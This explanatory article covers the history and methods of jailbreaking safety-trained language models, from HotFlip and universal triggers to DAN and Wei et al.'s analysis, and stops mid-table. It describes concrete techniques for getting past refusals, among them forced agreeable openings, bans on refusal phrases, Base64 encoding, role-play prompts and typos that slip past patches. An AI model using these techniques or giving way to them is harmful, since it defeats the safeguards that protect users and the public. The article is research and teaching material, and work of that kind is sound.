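# Jailbreaking language models through adversarial text: early attacks and later methods

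## What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's built-in limits. People began using it for chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when users started sharing prompts that got around its refusals. Researchers have since built jailbreaks by hand, by automated search and with the help of other language models. They usually compare methods by the share of harmful requests on which each one succeeds, but these comparisons can easily mislead when studies define "success" or "jailbreak" differently.

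### How a chat model reads, writes and refuses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In OpenAI's (2025) guide to the text format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." takes eight tokens, and the digit 2 is number 17 both times. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until it picks a token that means "stop". The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

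A conversation has to fit into that one sequence. The gpt-oss format gives every message a role. A system message holds settings such as the date, a developer message holds the application builder's instructions (usually called the system prompt), and user and assistant messages hold the conversation. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text. If instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models are meant to rank system above developer and developer above user, but this ranking is a tendency learned in training. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many weaknesses of these applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

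The format also limits what an attacker can do. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that a chatbot's user can write anything inside a message but cannot alter the markers or the earlier turns. The application adds the opening of the assistant's turn after the user's text, so the user does not control the last tokens before the reply. Controlling those tokens makes an attack much easier, and some earlier attacks on language models assumed that the attacker could. A few commercial interfaces do allow this by letting the caller write the first words of the reply.

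A model trained only to predict internet text follows instructions poorly, because the web contains few instructions paired with answers, and it reproduces the abuse and prejudice in that text. Developers therefore fine-tune it. In the pipeline that NIST describes, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It makes the opening words of a refusal likely after such a request, but it does not reliably remove the knowledge behind the harmful answer, so a jailbreak can still bring that knowledge out.

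Whether an answer counts as a jailbreak depends on the policy for the model, so it can vary between models. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wanted them to follow instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or "safe completion", meaning an answer that helps only as far as it safely can. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* regrouped the guidance under five values, including harm minimization.

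Models can also learn to refuse based on the wrong features of a request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studied models that wrongly refuse harmless questions and traced part of the problem to stock phrases in the safety-training data. Models trained on explanations alone made this mistake less often than models whose training answers all began with a fixed phrase, even a neutral one like "Thank you for asking!" If the wording of a harmless question can trigger a refusal, rewording a harmful question can plausibly prevent one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which changing the surface of the prompt removes the refusal even though the harmful intent stays the same.

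### The definition and its neighbours

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early, careful definition of a jailbreak. An attacker wants an answer to a prompt P, which asks for something the model was trained to avoid. The attacker instead submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack works if the model's response is on topic for P. In the paper's mild running example, P asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and P′ can be the same question in an encoding that safety training never covered.

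*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, writes the same idea more formally. With M for the model and T for the attacker's transformation,

P′ = T(P), R = M(P′), and the attack succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true.

The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, checks the response R against the original request P and is not given P′. T can change the text beyond recognition, so a judge that compared R with P′ might count a response as successful for continuing a story, even if it lacked the facts the attacker wanted from that story.

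In this scheme the attacker changes the input but not the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), by contrast, describes how researchers "jailbroke" GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. NIST classifies such attacks separately, as fine-tuning circumvention, which is useful because an attacker who can retrain a model has a power that ordinary users lack. T may also leave the request unchanged. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a special case, so resending a refused question until the model answers it is also an attack.

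People often confuse jailbreaks with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err. For example, replacing one word in a positive film review with a near-synonym may cause a program that sorts reviews to label it negative. A jailbroken model may make no such error; the problem is that it can answer the question competently. Wei and colleagues distinguish eliciting unsafe capabilities from causing mistakes. Usage is not settled, though. Carlini and colleagues call any input optimized to produce unwanted behaviour an adversarial example, including jailbreaks, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) treats jailbreaking as the class of adversarial attack that targets safety guardrails. The terms overlap because many of the methods for finding jailbreaks automatically came from work on adversarial examples.

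Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who attacks whom. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two examples. In the jailbreak, Alice manipulates her own prompt until a model gives her dangerous information it was trained to withhold. In the prompt injection, the attacker is a seller named Charlie and the victim is Bob, a well-meaning user. Charlie plants text on a product page that steers the shopping assistant in Bob's browser towards Charlie's goods.

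The terms for these attacks overlap. NIST and *From Models to Services* call Charlie's method indirect prompt injection and also recognize a direct kind, in which the user overrides the developer's instructions. A user who gets a recipe app to write a sonnet has done this, but it isn't a jailbreak, because the model wasn't trained to refuse sonnets. If the same user overrides the app's instructions to get something the model was trained to refuse, the attack is both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The two need different remedies. Better refusals would not help Bob, because his assistant wasn't asked for anything harmful.

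### Three test cases

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse, so making a model with no safety training write abuse is not a jailbreak. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used a search program called ARCA to change up to 30 tokens of a user's message so that a model would produce chosen toxic words. When the altered tokens came after the question, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model that nobody had trained to chat or refuse, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such output. Only the Vicuna result concerns jailbreaking, because GPT-2 had no refusal to overcome. The GPT-2 result shows how well the search could steer a model without safety training.

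A model may also answer a harmless question that it could have refused. Answering a permitted question is not a jailbreak, even if the subject is touchy, but some test sets include such questions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these had counted as successes with no attack. One of the 160 requests was about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. To guard against this problem, Wei and colleagues had limited their larger set of 317 requests to those that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined when asked plainly.

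The hardest replies to classify are those in which the model agrees to help and then gives a useless answer, though some of these are easy to rule out. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Vicuna harmful requests in languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back. In 31 of the 50 replies that their scoring program selected, the model had only translated the request into English, apparently because it treated translation as the task. Such a reply neither refuses nor answers the request, so it is not a jailbreak under any definition above.

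Definitions of a jailbreak differ on whether to count an answer that stays on topic but is vague or false. Wei and colleagues count it as a success for the attacker because they study whether the model fails to refuse, and they do not score quality. *SoK* defines success by whether the response fulfils the malicious intent of the request, which bad instructions arguably do not. Both positions are defensible, because research on safety training needs to know whether the refusal failed, while estimates of danger depend on what the attacker obtained. Problems arise when a paper measures only whether the model refused and then draws conclusions about danger, or the reverse.

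### What attackers can differ in

Access to the model makes the largest difference. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal states, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The attacker can then compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to each part of the input would shift the probability of a chosen reply, and use them to search for promising tokens. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and see what comes back. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that some black-box attackers see the probabilities of the output tokens and others see only the finished text. NIST calls an attack grey-box when the attacker knows part of the system.

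Attackers also differ in how many tries they get and whether they can learn from them. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one method sent a fixed science-fiction template and took a single response per request. Another reworded the request based on earlier replies and could draw up to 25 responses. A third used gradients to search for a string of 20 tokens over 250 steps, with 512 candidates at each step. It could go through up to 128,000 candidates but took only one final response per request, so counting responses alone would make it seem to take as little effort as the template. The number of queries also matters on a commercial service because the operator can see them and may block an account that sends thousands.

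The attack text need not be readable. A persuasive story has to make sense, but a string found by search can look like random characters, and Carlini and colleagues did not try to keep theirs meaningful. A user attacking a chatbot has no human reader to fool, although Charlie, whose text is on a public product page, might. Readability also becomes a constraint on jailbreaks once the developer adds a filter that rejects strange-looking text before it reaches the model.

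Two further properties determine how widely an attack can be used. An attack is universal if the same text, such as a string attached to each question, works on many different requests. It transfers if it also works on models other than the one it was built on. An attack can have either property without the other. For example, a string may work on a hundred requests to one model but fail on other models, or a prompt written for a single request may work on every chatbot on the market. The combination worries developers of closed models because an attacker could run a compute-intensive white-box search once on an open-weight model, then use the result against a commercial system whose weights are private.

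Researchers usually measure all of these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which the attack is judged to have succeeded. ASR depends on how success is judged. For the translation attack, Nguyen and colleagues got an average ASR of 96.0% across three models when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for content. ASR depends just as much on how many tries are allowed. Under the same language model grader, 50 harmful requests sent to Meta's Llama 2 with no attack scored 0% in the main benchmark, and 50% when the researchers sampled 100 answers to each request.

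## 2017 to 2021: altered text and trigger phrases

Before chatbots, attackers mostly targeted smaller models that sorted text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Researchers had already fooled image classifiers, and much of the early work on text tried to apply the same method to words.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and an attacker can change every number by a tiny amount. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each one so that a mistake becomes more likely. After a few such steps the model often gives the wrong label, though a person sees no difference. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write the attacker's problem as

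minimize ℓ(x′, y) subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one and y the correct label. The loss ℓ falls as the model gets closer to a mistake, ρ measures how noticeable the change is, and ε sets a limit on it. For images, ρ can be a simple distance between the two lists of numbers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 per pixel as an example of such a limit.

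Small changes to text are hard to make and hard to measure. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker can compute gradients for those numbers. But there are only as many embeddings as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A small step away from the embedding for "good" ends at a point that matches no token, so nobody could type the result, and rounding to the nearest token may just give "good" again. Measuring a change is difficult because, as Guo and colleagues point out, inserting "not" is a one-token edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object to counting altered words for the same reason, since one substitute may be a synonym and another the opposite.

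In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) had avoided the first problem by always substituting a real word. For each position, they picked the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the current one in roughly the directions given by the gradient. Changing about nine words in reviews that averaged 71 words made their classifier mislabel every review in its training set, but they did not try to keep the reviews meaningful.

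Other attacks did not use gradients. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs that models had to answer questions about. If the question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence might say that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881, and a model that mostly matched words would answer Chicago instead of Prague. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. In a variant tested on four models, a search program chose ten words to add without regard for grammar, and the score fell to 7%. Like the later suffix attacks on chatbots, this variant appends gibberish to text that otherwise stays intact.

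*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that replaced words in film reviews with synonyms to fool a classifier. The program kept a population of altered versions of each review, combined the ones that came closest to succeeding, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds. It made the classifier mislabel 97% of the reviews while changing 14.7% of the words on average.

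### HotFlip and the first-order token swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced an efficient way to use the gradient and still produce real text. It estimates the effect of every possible token swap and picks the best, rather than taking a small gradient step and looking for a nearby token.

The estimate comes from basic calculus. Write J for the model's loss, e for the embedding of the token now in some position, and g for the gradient of J with respect to that embedding. If the embedding moves by a small amount d, the loss changes by about d · g, the dot product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. Replacing the token moves the embedding from e to a new value e′, so d = e′ − e and

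change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g.

Suppose embeddings have two components, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.2). A candidate at (0, 1) would move the embedding by (−1, 1), which gives an estimated change in the loss of −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.7. A candidate at (1, 1) would move it by (0, 1), which gives an estimated change of −0.2, so an attacker who wants to lower the loss picks the first candidate.

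The attacker may want to raise or lower the loss, depending on what it measures. In HotFlip, the loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, so the attacker wants to raise it and would not change this token. In the trigger searches described below, the loss is measured against an output the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to lower it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mainly with characters and wrote the formula using one-hot vectors instead. Each vector is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the character's place in the alphabet. A swap changes the old character's 1 to 0 and the new character's 0 to 1, so the estimate is the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the embedding version above. The two versions agree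 because looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings.

Testing every possible single-character swap in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take 13,800 runs of the model. HotFlip ranks all these swaps after one forward run and one backward run, which computes the gradient. To make several changes, it uses beam search, which keeps the few best altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, adds another swap and again keeps the best.

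The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the loss changes linearly, and a swap can be too large a change for that to hold. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) therefore used the gradient only to narrow down the candidates, then ran the model on many of them to measure their actual effect. This version needed an average of 3.2 character changes to get an abusive comment past a toxicity classifier, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten, but each attack took almost three times as long. The later searches for triggers also rank candidates with a quick estimate, then test the best ones on the model.

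HotFlip's main target was a classifier that sorted news items into world, sports, business and science/technology. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved an item about the centenary of Soweto from world to science/technology, with 95% confidence. The attacker could change at most 10% of the characters, and only in ways that did not produce another known word. The classifier mislabeled more than 90% of the items, even when an attack counted as a success only if the classifier was at least 0.9 confident in the wrong label. When the required confidence was 0.5, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The typos lowered the median accuracy of crowd workers who sorted the items by only 1.78 points, from 87.49% to 85.71%.

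Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples along with normal ones. This cut the attacker's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, whereas training on random character changes cut it only to 95.63%. The model also made slightly fewer errors on unaltered news. The attacker's success rate remained high mainly because the training used a faster but weaker search than the attacker did.

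HotFlip needs the model's weights, but an attack developed with it on one model can work against another. Gil and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the edits their HotFlip variant made when attacking their own toxicity classifier. They used this network to alter 136 abusive comments and sent the results to Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective no longer rated 42% of them toxic, though it rated some of these "uncertain". In a separate check, human raters called 87.6% of altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

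### The demand that meaning survive

HotFlip worked much less well on whole words. A reader can usually recover a misspelt word, but replacing "good" with "bad" in a review changes its meaning, so a classifier is right to change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only substitutes with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps per review, they found 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

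Michel and colleagues proposed that an attack on machine translation should preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the translation. If the source's meaning could change, an attacker could turn "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly" and count the different translation as a success. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1, and d the fraction by which the translation's quality score falls. The attack succeeds if d > 1 − s, so if s is 0.9, the score must fall by more than a tenth.

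Many published attacks did not preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well two synonym attacks preserved a passage's meaning, and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable score. The method of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, and a newer one, TextFooler, averaged 3.28. Alzantot and colleagues had reported that volunteers gave altered reviews the original label 92.3% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a review can stay negative while its details change.

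Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits on synonyms to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. TextFooler had also seemed better than the older method, but under the same limits, the older method's search succeeded more often. Lenient judges can similarly distort comparisons of jailbreaks.

There was also some doubt about whether attackers needed to hide their changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports that a search found no compelling example of a real product or service in which an attack had to be indistinguishable from the original input. An attacker might prefer subtle changes, which can take longer to detect, but could still use obvious ones. Some work on classifiers still aims for similarity to the original, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers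 to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) lists it as one of its two aims.

### Triggers that work on many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, stopped altering the original text and looked for a short string that would cause a chosen output when added to any input. The user's text stays whole, so the string itself need not mean anything. For a trigger t, the objective is to

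minimize, over t, the average over inputs x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

where f is the model, "t; x" is the trigger followed by the input, ỹ is the output that the attacker wants, and L is the loss for that output. The averaging makes the trigger universal, because a token that helps on one review but hurts on most others raises the average loss.

The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" and repeats these steps:

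1. Put the current trigger before each input in a batch, run the model and average the gradients.
2. For each position in the trigger, rank every token in the vocabulary with HotFlip's estimate and shortlist the best, for example the top 20.
3. Go through the positions from left to right, try the shortlisted tokens in each, and measure the real loss on the batch. Keep the best few versions of the trigger, for example five, before moving to the next position.

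Testing more candidates per position greatly improved the results. Keeping several versions of the trigger made little or no difference against classifiers but helped substantially against models that answer questions about a passage.

A nonsensical three-word trigger cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment, because putting a word like "awful" before a positive review would predictably make the classifier more likely to label it negative.

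Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* with triggers that did contain such words. Choosing the best of some randomly drawn words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 11%, compared with 9% for the gradient search. They then added filters for grammar and fluency, which produced phrases like "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and accuracies as low as 4%. But a review that opens with those words is arguably negative, so it is unclear how many of these answers were mistakes.

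Some triggers exploited patterns in the training data. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model call 99.43% of the valid inferences contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the dataset, so the model had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of one. The trigger worked just as well on a model that was not used to find it, whose accuracy on those examples fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

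Triggers transferred less reliably between question-answering models. One trigger made the model it was built on answer "New York" to 46.7% of "where" questions, but the rate was only 5.9% on a model with different embeddings. Searching for a trigger against two versions of the first model at once raised the rate on the second model to 30.7%, but the rate on another unseen model fell from 9.4% to 8.4%.

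The experiment closest to jailbreaking used GPT-2, and its goal was to elicit a type of content instead of a label. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made GPT-2 likely to produce similar text. They first included examples of user input in the search, but leaving them out worked about as well. The resulting trigger, six tokens of nonsense, led the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to produce explicit racism in 63% of 100 samples. The search used only this version, but the trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version, where 58% of outputs were explicitly racist. One of the six tokens names a racial group, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples.

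### AutoPrompt and GBDA

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used trigger search to find out what models had already learned. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill in blanks in text. To test whether a model could recognise sentiment, they gave it a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and checked whether it gave a higher probability to words associated with praise or with criticism. The search chose trigger tokens that made the right words more likely across many reviews.

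At each step, AutoPrompt ranks all tokens for one position by e′ · g and then tests the top k, with k set to 10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments. Here g is the gradient of the log probability of the right answer, so a higher score is better. AutoPrompt can drop e from HotFlip's formula because e · g is the same for every candidate.

The best prompts were strings of mostly unrelated words, but they worked better than sensible ones. RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of test reviews correctly with an AutoPrompt prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one; BERT labelled 82.3% and 63.2% correctly. On a test of factual knowledge, the model's first answer was right 43.3% of the time, against 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt. Shin and colleagues describe prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a bad prompt can fail to draw out knowledge the model has. A jailbreak search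 also relies on the possibility that one prompt can draw out what another doesn't. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reuses the token swap to find suffixes that get chat models to comply.

GBDA, the gradient-based distributional attack of Guo and colleagues, instead makes the text continuous during the search. Each position holds a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. With the two candidates from the earlier example, a position that is 70% (0, 1) and 30% (1, 1) gives the model (0.3, 1). There may be no token with that embedding, but gradient descent can shift the probabilities smoothly. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and, at a low temperature, keeps each mixture close to a single token. After the search, the program draws real tokens from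 the probabilities and tests the resulting texts until one fools the model or the program reaches a limit.

GBDA also adds two penalties to the loss, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and another for text whose meaning drifts from the original. On the news dataset that HotFlip had used, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. An earlier attack that Guo and colleagues considered arguably the best available had reduced it to 10.6%.

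This success did not carry over to chat models. Carlini and colleagues later used GBDA in the toxic-word test described above, with the altered tokens after the question. It succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna. They cautioned that such failures did not show that the models were safe, because the search programs failed even when the researchers knew a successful input existed.

### Why the GPT-2 trigger was not yet a jailbreak

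Like later jailbreak suffixes, the GPT-2 trigger was a nonsense string that worked with many inputs, transferred to a second model and made a language model write offensive text. Wallace and colleagues also used gradients to find it. But as in the toxic-word test, the attack had no refusal to overcome. GPT-2 rarely wrote racist text in the control test, but it was not refusing to do so. It simply continued the text it received, and a user who typed the opening lines of a racist rant could presumably have got more of the same. Any explicitly racist output also counted as a success, whereas a jailbreaker wants an answer to a particular forbidden request.

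The same toxic-word test gives some idea of how much safety training matters, because Carlini and colleagues ran it on both LLaMA, which had no explicit safety training, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that did. With the altered tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. With the tokens before the question, it succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna. Safety training therefore seems to have made a large difference when the tokens came after the question, but when they came before it, the attack barely worked even without safety training.

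Jailbreakers also do not have to preserve the input's meaning. Rando and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what counts as a failure. Whether a classifier has made a mistake depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever the user typed to get them, so there is no natural limit on how far the input may change. An attacker can add gibberish or wrap the request in a story, as long as the response still answers the original request. HotFlip capped character changes at a tenth of the text, and later attacks use such changes again in the form of random edits.

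This freedom makes attacks harder to compare and to defend against. With images, researchers could test every attack under the same limit on pixel changes, and could prove that some defences held within such a limit. Rando and colleagues see no equally meaningful limit for jailbreaks. They also note that counting every input that leads to harmful text as an attack would include asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence, which reveals no new weakness.

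## 2022 to 2023: jailbreaks written by hand

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, which gave the public a safety-trained model to attack. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and asked users for feedback. A million people signed up in about a week, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* (2022). Earlier GPT-3 models had a public test page, but Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, called ChatGPT by far the most accessible interface of its kind he had seen.

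Users got past ChatGPT's refusals in less than a day. Almost a week after the release, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) collected their methods and tried them again. Some had already stopped working. One method, telling ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode, worked on 4 December. Within days, ChatGPT was replying that it had only a default mode, although this fix was partial.

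### DAN and its patches

The best-known handwritten jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker posted it on Reddit in December 2022. After seeing users make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl", he asked it to play an AI with no rules. As DAN, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for killing President Kennedy and predicted to the minute when AI would escape human control. These answers were made up, but they still got around OpenAI's training for ChatGPT to avoid controversial opinions.

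Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked on certain subjects, such as covid-19. They reworded it and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game. The character started with 35 points, lost some for each refusal and would cease to exist at zero. Users couldn't carry out this threat, but many reported that it brought ChatGPT back into character. The computer scientist Luis Ceze told The Washington Post that the model was only predicting likely next words. A frightened, obedient reply is a plausible continuation of a text containing a death threat. This explanation may be right, but DAN 5.0 also came with other new instructions, and users' anecdotes aren't enough to determine which of them mattered.

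Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* covered the next few days. DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February, and two more versions followed on 7 February. By then, ChatGPT would play DAN for Vice's reporters but declined, "even as DAN", to say the worst word in its vocabulary. Users kept going for different reasons. Walker wanted to see how strict the limits were, while the creator of DAN 6.0 objected to what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that for others it was "like a video game".

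OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either outlet, so users had to infer the patches from ChatGPT's behaviour. In March 2023, however, Willison quoted a description of how OpenAI set one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. This is a form of the adversarial training that Ebrahimi and colleagues had tried on their news classifier. Sean McGregor, who founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Business Insider that users' jailbreak queries were also helping the company build its guardrails.

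### The prompts people shared

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the jailbreaks that users were sharing. They collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by users' tags. As a check, three people labelled 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts by hand. The three agreed with one another almost perfectly, but this does not show how often their labels matched the tags. An earlier version of the study covered six months and 6,387 prompts.

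Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once (632), while 28 continued for more than 100 days. The most persistent, a Discord user, posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Some Discord users asked others not to share prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

Shen and colleagues grouped similar jailbreaks by counting the character edits needed to turn one into another. Only 11 of the 131 resulting groups had at least nine members. The group with DAN and its close variants spread most widely. Its first prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, weeks after Walker's post, so the collection missed the earliest DAN prompts. The group stopped spreading after October 2023.

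In other large groups of jailbreaks, users claimed that ChatGPT had a special developer mode, set up a fictional world, or asked for two replies from characters who always disagreed. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts. Many resembled the harmless prompts people used for role-playing games, which makes it hard to filter jailbreaks by subject.

To measure success rates, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and combined each prompt with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked every question five times. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a response that described a harmful tool without explaining how to make it was a failure. The 55 prompts had an average success rate of 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best prompt exceeded 99%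 on each.

The average is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak. It answered 96.7% of the questions on political lobbying, and the jailbreaks lowered this to 89.6%, partly because some characters refused to discuss anything outside their role. The questions about illegal activity are a better test because GPT-3.5 answered only 5.3% of them without a jailbreak. It answered 51.7% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the most effective one.

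The 55 prompts succeeded an average of 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version, where asking without a jailbreak succeeded 41.6% of the time. When a prompt that had stopped working was included, the model would not even answer "what is the result of 1 + 1". Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognized the jailbreak prompts.

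If so, it depended heavily on their wording. Adding typos to 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average success rate recovered less, peaking at 38.8% with typos in 5% of the words. Three prompts from smaller groups still exceeded 80% without any changes.

### Two explanations for why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why such prompts worked and used them to design new attacks.

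They called the first one "competing objectives". A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two. For example, users in a normal chat can't write the start of the model's reply, but an attacker can ask the model to begin with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. A refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic "yes" in the text the model learned from, so the model is then more likely to answer than to refuse.

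Another attack tells the model not to apologize, add disclaimers or use words common in refusals. This makes the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and once the model has started to answer, it tends to continue. DAN also fits the pattern, since it gives the model a long list of instructions for playing the character and asks it to begin replies with the character's name.

The other cause, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. The main example was Base64, a standard encoding that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that "cat" becomes "Y2F0". Large models learn to read Base64 from the web, but safety training probably included few requests written in it. Misspellings, rare output formats and requests for text in the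 style of a particular website may exploit the same gap. The ciphers and translations used in later attacks may do so too.

Wei and colleagues compared 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their smaller test set had 32 requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's attack tests, so the developers had already had a chance to train against such requests. The researchers labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They set the models to choose the most likely token each time, which removed most of the randomness.

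The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ask for the opening "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
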